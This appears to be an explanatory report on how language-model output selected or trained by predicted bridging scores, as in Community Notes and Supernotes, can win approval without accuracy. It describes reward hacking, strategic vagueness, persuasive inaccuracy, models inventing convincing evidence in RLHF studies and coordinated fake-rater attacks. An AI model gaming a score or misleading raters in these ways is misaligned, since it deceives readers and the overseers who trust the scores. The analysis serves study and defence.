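# How language models can game predicted bridging scores

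## What a bridging score measures and how it can be gamed

A bridging score is high when people who usually disagree approve of the same text. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if the note's bridging score passes a fixed threshold. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems. Researchers have also used such scores to find statements that a divided group can endorse, and some have proposed them as a training signal for language models.

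Community Notes was designed for human writers. A language model can produce a hundred versions of a note in the time a person takes to write one, and software can then pick the version with the highest predicted score. Whether that version is also the most accurate or useful depends on what raises the score.

### Why platforms score agreement across divides

When texts are chosen by average approval and most raters share a viewpoint, the text that pleases the majority wins. Birdwatch, the small pilot of Community Notes that Twitter opened in January 2021, had this defect because it passed a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", whoever gave them. A coordinated group could also get a note passed by voting together. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with members of the team that built the system, Jay Baxter recalls that they could not just add up the votes because the data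 and code were both public. They tried several families of algorithm before settling on one that looks for agreement between people whose past ratings conflict.

The technology researcher Aviv Ovadya named the general idea. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) criticised engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by how likely each item is to draw clicks, comments or viewing time. He argued that people attend to threats and outrage, so this kind of ranking directs attention to divisive posts, and politicians and journalists who need attention learn to produce more of them. He proposed favouring items that lead to "positive interactions across diverse audiences", including on divisive topics. His early examples included Birdwatch and Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan has used to find common ground on policy.

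Ovadya's case depends on writers responding to whatever a ranking rewards. He uses the same reasoning against chronological feeds, which reward frequent posting. But writers who adapt to rankings based on engagement or recency will also adapt to a bridging score, sometimes in ways nobody wanted, so the benefit Ovadya hoped for and the gaming come from the same mechanism.

### The Community Notes model

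Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model that replaced the 84% rule. They had two goals: to find notes that are objectively informative, and to find notes that a broad cross-section of users see as helpful. Their method, matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems, where it serves to guess how a viewer will rate a film. In its current form it codes each rating as 1 ("helpful"), 0.5 ("somewhat helpful") or 0 ("not helpful") and models it as a sum:

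rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u, compared with other raters.
- f_u is the rater factor, a number that stands for rater u's viewpoint.
- f_n is the note factor, which stands for the viewpoint that note n appeals to.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's ratings that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. Community Notes uses it as the bridging score.

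The product f_u · f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. A program learns all the values from people's ratings, choosing them together so that the sums come close to those ratings. Raters who vote alike end up with similar factors. X uses a single number for each rater's factor. According to *Community Notes by X*, a walk-through of the algorithm on the forum LessWrong, negative factors roughly match the political left and positive ones the right.

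*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric picture of the note intercept. With the raters' own values held fixed, each rating of a note is a point on a graph, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. Scoring the note means finding the straight line that best fits these points. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept. The intercept is therefore, loosely, the rating the model predicts from someone in the exact middle.

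The same picture shows how the model treats one-sided support. Suppose that only raters at −0.5 have rated a note, and all of them gave it a 1. Many lines pass through that point. A flat line would attribute the approval to the note itself, and a steep line would attribute it to shared viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues choose among the lines by penalizing large values, with a penalty five times heavier for intercepts (0.15) than for factors (0.03). If μ and i_u are zero and there are enough raters to force the line through the point, the line with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.44. With equal penalties, it would be 0.80. The fit therefore attributes approval to viewpoint as far as it can, and a note gets a high intercept only when raters with different factors approve of it.

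The usual threshold for showing a note is an intercept of about 0.40. In the original version, a note at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and notes in between needed more ratings. In X's public data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that about 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status required for display.

### A worked example

An invented post claims that crime in a city doubled after the council cut the police budget, but police records show a rise of 4%. One note gives the 4% figure and links to the records. A second note says that crime figures depend on how one counts and that readers may want to consult official sources. Five people rate each note. Four have a rater factor of −0.5, and the fifth, who shares the politics of the post, has a factor of +0.5. To simplify the arithmetic, this example sets μ and i_u to zero and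 omits the penalties.

| Note | Four raters at −0.5 | One rater at +0.5 | Average | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and accurate | 1 each | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Vague | 0.7 each (expected) | 0.7 (expected) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For the specific note, the line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5 and crosses the middle at 0.5. For the vague note the line is flat at 0.7. (Neither figure should be held against X's threshold of 0.40, which applies to what remains after μ, i_u and the penalties have taken their share.)

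The score's merit is that one side cannot raise it by outnumbering the other. If 400 people were at −0.5 instead of four, the specific note's average would rise to 0.998 while its intercept stayed at 0.5, because with two groups placed like this the intercept is the midpoint between their averages. But the same property puts the notes in the wrong order. Although the accurate note has the highest average, the bridging score ranks it second, behind a note that tells readers nothing about crime in the city.

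How often this would happen depends on the fifth rater's expected rating of the specific note, q. The specific note's intercept is (1 + q)/2, which exceeds the vague note's once q passes 0.4. So vagueness raises the score when the plain fact is itself unwelcome to one side, but lowers it when opponents will accept the fact with moderate enthusiasm. Baxter thinks the second situation is common. He says in the interview that people who disagree on most things can often agree on a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier. His interviewer had looked through some highly polarised notes and found them less specific than the successful ones, the reverse of what the example would suggest. But this is one reader's impression of notes written by people, few of whom will have tested dozens of wordings against a score.

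### Quality, measured score and predicted score

This report distinguishes three quantities. Quality is how accurate, informative and useful to readers on all sides a text is, which is what the designers care about. The measured score is the number the model computes after people have rated the text. The predicted bridging score is another model's estimate of that number, made before anyone rates the text.

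Decent evidence suggests that the measured score tracks quality to some degree. Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with and without notes. In their December 2021 survey, notes picked by matrix factorisation made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction for matrix factorisation was 26%. Republicans in particular found its notes more helpful than those chosen by the older methods, by about ten percentage points. However, the test measures whether readers stopped agreeing with the post, and a confidently worded note that is wrong could have the same effect.

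A note's measured score can differ from its quality for several reasons. People rate the quality they perceive, and Wojcik and colleagues warn that a well-sourced note can fail because it sounds combative, while a weakly sourced one can succeed by appealing to assumptions that large groups share. Some assumptions shared by opposed groups are false. Notes also receive few ratings; the median note in the pilot had four. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives careful and careless raters equal influence. The original algorithm also gave raters an incentive to conform, because it discarded those who matched the provisional verdict on fewer than 66% of the notes that counted. *Community Notes by X* points out that this asks people to rate honestly and guess the consensus with the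 same rating.

A second set of errors makes the predicted score differ from the measured one. Some systems predict the score directly from the text. Others use a simulated jury, in which a model predicts how each of a set of raters would rate the text and a formula combines the results. Selvam and colleagues built a direct predictor. It converts a note into a list of 1,024 numbers that summarise its wording, and a small neural network turns these into estimates of the note's intercept and factor. The estimates were moderately accurate, although the predictor doesn't use the post under discussion or the contents of linked pages. If the "4%" in the note about crime were changed to "40%", a predictor like this would have almost no information with which to detect the error, whereas human raters might at least open the link.

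*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same distinction for reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings so that developers can use the predictions to select another model's outputs or train that model. A reward model can predict the ratings incorrectly, and raters can also misjudge what they really want. The paper's experiments deal only with the first kind of error. A better predictor would reduce only that kind, so it is a partial remedy at most. Even a perfect predictor would rank the vague note in the example above higher, because that note really does get the higher score.

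### Goodhart's law

Developers can use a predicted score to shape a language model's output in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts, and a program scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model after each batch of text to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. After many rounds, the model writes that way from the start. If vague drafts score higher, both methods favor vague text, even if the model has nothing like an intention to deceive.

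Both methods turn a measure into a target, the situation Goodhart's law describes. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it. The adage does not explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and a bridging score is open to all of them.

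*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of plain noise. Of a hundred drafts, the one with the highest predicted score probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error by the predictor. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect for a simple case, in which the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. Of each point by which a text's score exceeds the average, the share that reflects real quality is

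Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. This effect may partly explain the fall from 41% to 26% between the two Birdwatch surveys, though the notes also differed. The team used the earlier survey to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen for its results on noisy data tends to do worse when it is measured again. This kind of noise is fairly harmless, because a higher score still means higher expected quality, even though the real gain is smaller than the scores suggest.

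*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes text outside the range in which score and quality were correlated. In notes by human volunteers, a calm tone may well accompany careful work, but a note optimised for calm until nothing in it could annoy anyone no longer corrects the post. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Gao and colleagues suspect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the outright declines in quality they observed.

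*Causal* Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Diligent writers cite sources, so notes with links tend to be more accurate, but adding a link to a false note does not make it any truer. *Adversarial* Goodhart arises when someone deliberately manipulates the measure for their own ends, for example an operator whose accounts pose as opponents and then all praise the same note. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this form in their experiments because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to carry out such strategies, and they warned against extrapolating from that judgement.

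Over-optimisation means pushing a predicted score so far that the quality it is meant to track levels off or falls. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this the weak law when further optimisation is useless and the strong law when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, with long tails favouring harm. For a bridging score, the risk of harm therefore depends on how far a text's score can exceed its worth. The discrepancy is small for a slightly bland note and very large for a persuasive falsehood that both sides applaud.

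### How text can win without being better

The vague note in the worked example shows *strategic vagueness*, in which the writer or the selection process leaves out specific claims because each would lose some group's approval. Other methods keep the appearance of content. *Strategic ambiguity* uses wording that opposed groups each read as supporting their own view. For example, a supporter of the cut who reads "The official figures show what the budget decision really did" will think of the modest 4%, while a critic will think of the rise. *Both-sides framing* presents opposed views without saying how well the evidence supports each. A note could report that supporters of the cut call crime stable and critics call it out of control, without mentioning that the records refute the claim that crime doubled. Each clause might be true, and readers on both sides may find the note fair.

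Persuasive inaccuracy means making a definite claim that is convincing but false. For example, a note might state in a neutral tone that the police department's annual report gives the rise as 40%, and link to a real report that contains no such figure. The note scores well if raters judge it by its tone and the presence of a link. Cross-group approval protects against this only if someone on at least one side checks the claim. Partisans have the most reason to check claims that hurt their own side, so both sides can miss an error that hurts neither.

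A writer can also choose easy topics. A system might write notes on a doctored photograph of a shark in a flooded street rather than on the post about crime. Baxter says in the interview that on subjects where everyone agrees, raters will call a note helpful even if the writing or the source is not quite as good, and that the bar rises with polarisation. Every note on the easy posts may be sound, and the writer's success rate will look excellent, but the contested posts go without notes. Scores for individual notes cannot measure this loss of coverage.

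### Gaming by writers and gaming by raters

All these strategies change the text and leave the raters honest. People who approve of a vague note really do approve of it, so an audit of the ratings would find nothing wrong. Raters can also game the score without any change to the text. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts that pass as separate people. Coordinated accounts can produce apparent agreement between opposed raters, which Selvam and colleagues call synthetic consensus.

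In the worked example, the specific note's intercept rises by 0.5 if the lone rater at +0.5 changes a 0 to a 1, but moves by only 0.125 if one of the four raters at −0.5 changes a vote. One account on the side with fewer raters therefore affects the intercept as much as four on the other side. The model infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings alone, so an account's owner can make it appear to hold whichever viewpoint they need by rating old notes accordingly. X runs additional checks against this kind of coordination.

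The remedies also differ. Suspicious rating patterns can expose false raters, but catching a misleading text that honest people like requires judging the text by something other than their approval. Both kinds of gaming can use some of the same tools, however. Selvam and colleagues built their text-based predictor to work out how planted accounts should vote to look like real partisans, and someone could also use such a predictor to rank drafts.

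## Experiments on optimising predicted approval too far

Several research teams have measured what happens to text when a developer pushes a predicted approval score very hard. Their predictors estimated the approval of a typical rater or of a majority. None used a bridging score, which would require opposed groups to agree. But a predicted bridging score is also a learned estimate of human ratings, so it should be open to the same kind of failure. The numbers depend on the predictor and the kind of text, so they are not forecasts for Community Notes.

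### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because each point on the curve takes many ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

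The gold score corresponds to the measured bridging score, so its fall is a loss of real approval. Accuracy could start to decline earlier.

Gao and colleagues needed a unit for the amount of optimisation. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each text is before and after:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes text y, π(y) is the probability that the optimised process returns it, and the sum runs over all possible texts. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is 0 if optimisation has changed nothing, and 1 nat if every text the process now returns has become about 2.7 times as likely as before.

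For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends on n alone. Rank everything the model could write by predicted score, and let u be a text's place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n drafts lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a text at u by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected drafts gives

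KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 nats for ten drafts and 3.6 nats for a hundred, the number the note-writing system Supernotes uses. Each further tenfold increase in the number of drafts adds only about 2.3 nats.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

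The unoptimised model's average score is set to zero. The coefficient α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with 60,000 and found that its prediction was still accurate.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and two values of β, all chosen only for illustration.

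| Drafts | KL (nats) | d | True score, β = 0.2 | True score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The curve peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts, and choosing from a hundred drafts already captures 94% of the possible gain. With β = 0.4, the peak is at about twelve drafts. Choosing from a hundred then loses more than a quarter of the peak gain, and choosing from 1,400 gives text no better than a random draft. Whether a hundred drafts is a cautious limit therefore depends on β, which none of these experiments estimated for a bridging predictor.

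Reinforcement learning has its own fitted coefficients, and its curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It produces a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

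Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the writing model mattered less than one might expect. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual way to limit a model's drift in reinforcement learning, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

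Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh ratings as the writing model changes. If the coefficients stay constant, splitting the optimisation into k rounds would raise the final true score by βd log k. This result is mildly encouraging for Community Notes, where new ratings keep arriving, but retraining would not recover the part of the predicted gain that was only noise.

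### When more selection helps and when it hurts

Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the question mathematically, for methods that select among a model's drafts without changing the model. They compare choosing the top-scoring draft to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A larger pool of drafts is more likely to include one whose score is a large overestimate.

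They prove that as n grows, the average true score under best-of-n selection either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The score can follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, but it can also rise steadily, fall steadily from the first extra draft, or fall and then recover. The vague note about crime suggests how an immediate decline could happen. If a predictor gives the vaguer of any two drafts a higher score, even best-of-2 selection makes notes less informative.

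Because there is at most one turning point, a developer can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues built an algorithm, HedgeTune, that does this using texts with both predicted and true scores. They also tested selection rules that rely less strictly on the predicted score. In soft best-of-n, a program picks a draft at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the predicted score, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the highest-scoring draft. In their experiments, this kind of hedging reduced the damage and took little computation. True scores are difficult to get for notes because an operator would have to show real raters weak drafts as well as strong ones, and would also need fact-checkers if the aim is accuracy.

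An operator can also optimise a score by editing a model's standing instructions, without training the model or generating many drafts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical paper with no new model experiments, cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The pass rate rose because the prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. An operator who keeps adjusting a note-writing prompt in response to scores could unintentionally get a similar result.

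Wahi also warns against treating KL divergence as a measure of danger. A small divergence is enough to do harm if the exploitable kind of text was already common. But a predictor that overrates every text by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The best-of-n formula also gives only an upper bound on the divergence, since a hundred drafts offer little real choice if the model keeps writing the same one.

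### Training on simulated buyers, voters and readers

A single gold score gives little information about what over-optimised text looks like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined the content. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

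For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different persona, commented on the versions and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to write more like the version the majority preferred. The second method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag false or harmful content.

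The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons against their untrained versions, a modest gain in approval. The next table shows the share of texts flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
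| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten shares rose, but most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also combines figures from different runs, reporting Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share next to Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

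El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex, education and income. Approval rose again, as did populism and misrepresentation. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The link between approval and false content therefore depends a good deal on who the simulated audience is. This matters for simulated juries because their designers have to decide how to represent each group.

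Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the rate with simulated buyers. Participants picked the description that made them more likely to buy and were not asked about accuracy.

In all these runs a majority decided. El and Zou did not test a bridging requirement, under which both sides must approve, but it would probably have blocked some of the bad content. One trained model's campaign statement attacked the "radical progressive left", which should lower its approval on the left. But another model's output described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description, and a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80 when the article reported at least 78. Neither invention is likely to put off one political side more than the other, so a bridging requirement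 would add little protection against them.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared human approval directly with correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard method of training a model on predicted human ratings. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check code that way.

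People with relevant experience then judged the outputs, with three minutes for an answer or ten for a program. They approved of more outputs after the models were trained, but correctness hardly improved. With the specialised reward model, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that the evaluators wrote.

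The result is now in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The code cut the passages so short that for about 86–88% of questions the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward model's input did not include the passage at all. A model trained under those conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

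They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, along with the predicted reward. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance and the reward hacking did not return, so missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team maintains that the missing information was part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information.

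The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary, well-built RLHF. It may be more relevant to bridging scores than its critics' verdict suggests, because the disputed condition is normal there. The predictor that Selvam and colleagues built sees neither the post nor the linked pages, just as the reward model never saw the passage. A note writer with web access could at least find the right answer, but such a predictor would give it little incentive to choose that answer over a merely plausible one.

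### Requiring every group's predicted approval

One possible defence is to build a separate predictor for each group and score a draft by the lowest of their predictions, so that it scores well only if every predictor rates it highly. The closest evidence comes from work on ensembles, in which several reward models score the same text.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with five proxies. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With the minimum or the disagreement penalty, best-of-n selection showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 drafts, or 8.4 nats. With the mean, it did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.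 In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also took a small KL penalty. Taking the minimum works because, if four proxies overrate a text and the fifth rates it correctly, the combined score is the correct one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks and checked the resulting texts for recurring faults. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five base models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But in summarisation and dialogue, two reward models with different bases gave their top scores to different drafts, out of 16, more than half the time. Reward models with the same base tended to overrate the same texts,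 so ensembles worked better when their members had different bases.

Even the most varied ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. Summaries became too long when models were rewarded for quality and too short when they were rewarded for factual consistency, and the assistant models overused formulaic answer formats. The short summaries resemble strategic vagueness, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores, so its success in the gold-model experiment may not generalise.

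*UMM-RM* (2025) surveys later designs, including ensembles that save compute by having several scoring heads share one base model, and single models made by averaging the parameters of several models. The finding about shared bases is a reason for caution about the ensembles, because their scoring heads share the component that made errors coincide.

Predictors for opposed groups have one advantage over an ordinary ensemble because they learn from different people's ratings. But a developer would probably build them on the same base model, and opposed groups share some habits, such as trusting a calm tone or a link. The invented numbers below show why these similarities matter. For each draft, real approval is the same in both groups.

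| Draft | Real approval | Predicted, group A | Predicted, group B | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploits an error about group A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Exploits an error about both groups | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If only the first two drafts exist, the mean selects the bad one and the minimum selects the sound one. Once the third draft is added, both rules select it. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one will be like the third.

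The note intercept gives less protection than the minimum. In the simplified two-group case, the intercept is the midpoint between the groups' averages, so overrating one group's approval by 0.4 raises the predicted intercept by 0.2. A developer who simulates a jury and then applies the Community Notes formula is therefore closer to using the mean, and would have to add a minimum separately to get its protection.

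However, adding a minimum gives vague notes a greater advantage. In the police budget example, the specific note had a higher intercept than the vague one once its opponents' expected rating passed 0.4. With the minimum, that rating would have to pass 0.7. The minimum guards against faulty predictors, but it would also reject more of the specific notes that one side dislikes, even if every prediction were correct.

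## Supernotes and the proposal to train on community feedback

Supernotes is the best-documented system that selects text by a predicted bridging score. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Baxter and colleagues describe building it for posts that had proposed Community Notes but none with enough support to appear. This was the case for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. The team suspected that some notes take a side, so people on the other side reject them, and that useful facts are often scattered over several notes, none of which is enough on its own. A Supernote merges the existing notes into one text, which a simulated jury has scored for its appeal to people of different views.

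One of the paper's examples starts with a post reporting that President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt if re-elected. Contributors had proposed three notes. The first cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans to argue that a president has no authority to do this and that Biden could not keep the promise. The second predicted bluntly that he wouldn't do it. The third pointed out that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote says that Biden cannot cancel medical debt unilaterally and cites the ruling, then introduces the plan for credit reports with "However".

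This text is much better than the vague note about crime because it makes two definite claims and links to a source for each. But it omits the first note's conclusion that Biden could not keep the promise, and it now includes something to please each party. It also repeats the first writer's inference from student loans to medical debt as settled fact.

### Writing and scoring the drafts

De and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 100 drafts for each post. To vary the drafts, they gave it different selections and orderings of the existing notes, using only notes that called the post misleading and had not yet received a verdict. They also included the tags raters had attached to each note, such as "Argumentative or biased language". They prompted the model to maximise consensus among raters with diverse opinions, use unbiased language and good sources, and avoid inventing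 facts.

The team also optimised the prompt, by trying several templates on a sample of posts and keeping the one whose winning drafts had the highest average predicted score and the fewest filter violations. The 3.6 nats from best-of-100 selection therefore don't include all the optimisation pressure on the text.

The simulated jury consists of real Community Notes raters, drawn at random, and a neural network predicts how each would vote. The network receives embeddings of the post and the draft note, each a list of 512 numbers that summarises the text. It also receives two numbers about the juror from the Community Notes model, the rater factor and the leniency term. It then estimates the probability that the juror would vote "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". De and colleagues trained the network on 2.1 million public ratings of English notes, sorted by date so that they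 could test it on later notes than those it was trained on.

The program draws each juror's vote at random according to the predicted probabilities. Suppose that every juror has a 60% chance of voting "helpful" and a 20% chance of each other vote. If the program always recorded the most likely vote, the jury would be unanimous and the intercept would be about 0.6, the maximum. With random drawing, the average vote in this example is 0.7 rather than 1. On past notes, random drawing reduced the average error in the predicted intercept from 0.16 to 0.09.

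The last step uses the Community Notes formula to convert the votes into a note intercept. Let y_j be juror j's vote after subtracting μ and the juror's leniency. The program finds the note intercept i_n and note factor f_n that minimise

Σ (y_j − i_n − f_j · f_n)²

where f_j is the juror's rater factor. The solution satisfies

i_n = ȳ − f_n · f̄

where ȳ and f̄ are the jury's averages. If the jurors' viewpoints average out to zero, the predicted bridging score is simply the average adjusted vote, much as in the two-group case. De and colleagues suggest that a more polarised jury might suit sensitive political posts, but if that jury is evenly balanced, the score is still an average.

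Drawing votes at random also adds noise unrelated to the text. Each draft is scored by a newly drawn jury, so two identical drafts can get different scores, and picking the top draft of a hundred favours lucky draws. Because the fitted intercept is a weighted sum of the votes, a program could enter each juror's expected vote (0.7 in the example) and get the same score on average without this noise. The paper compares random drawing only with using each juror's most likely vote.

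### What the jury and the filters miss

The network's inputs do not include the linked pages, so a draft gets the same score whether or not its source supports it. The inputs also leave out images and video, although 59% of the posts in the later experiment contained images. The network has no information about events after its training data ends. If a city published new crime figures yesterday, the network would score a note citing them by how closely the note resembles older ones.

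The description of the jurors is just as limited. Two people with the same factor and leniency get identical predictions for every note. The network therefore predicts the same ratings for a criminologist who would recognise a wrong figure at once as for anyone else with the same politics and leniency. This removes the benefit a real jury can get from having one member who knows the subject.

Filters remove some drafts before the jury scores them. Two of the filters use a language model to judge, yes or no, whether the draft's language is neutral and unbiased and whether it avoids speculation and opinion. The others check mechanically that every link is valid and appears in the existing notes, and that the text is no longer than 280 characters, excluding links.

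The link rule rejected the most drafts, at 8%. The rate was 22% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the drafts. Most of the bad links were truncated copies of real ones, and a few were invented. The filters for argumentative or unclear language rejected less than 2%, probably because the prompt already includes instructions to avoid both.

A false statement next to a genuine link passes all of these filters. If a contributor to the crime post had mistyped the 4% rise as 40% and linked to the real police records, a Supernote that copied the error in a calm tone would still be neutral, free of opinion, short enough and correctly linked. The vague note would pass too, because no filter requires a draft to answer the post's claim.

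Supernotes' main protection against invented facts is that GPT-4o-mini only summarises notes people have written and does no research of its own. A false claim therefore has to come from one of those notes or from a mistake in merging them. But the community has not yet approved these notes, and De and colleagues acknowledge that some may be inaccurate.

### How well the jury predicts real ratings

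The network predicted individual ratings with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. For "helpful" votes, the AUC is the chance that the network gave a randomly chosen "helpful" rating a higher probability of being "helpful" than a randomly chosen rating that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because there are three possible votes, the single figure must combine several such comparisons.

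An AUC of 0.85 is good, but some of that performance probably doesn't come from the text. Some raters approve of nearly everything, and the network has information about each rater's leniency. Identifying generous raters doesn't help it rank a hundred drafts for the same post.

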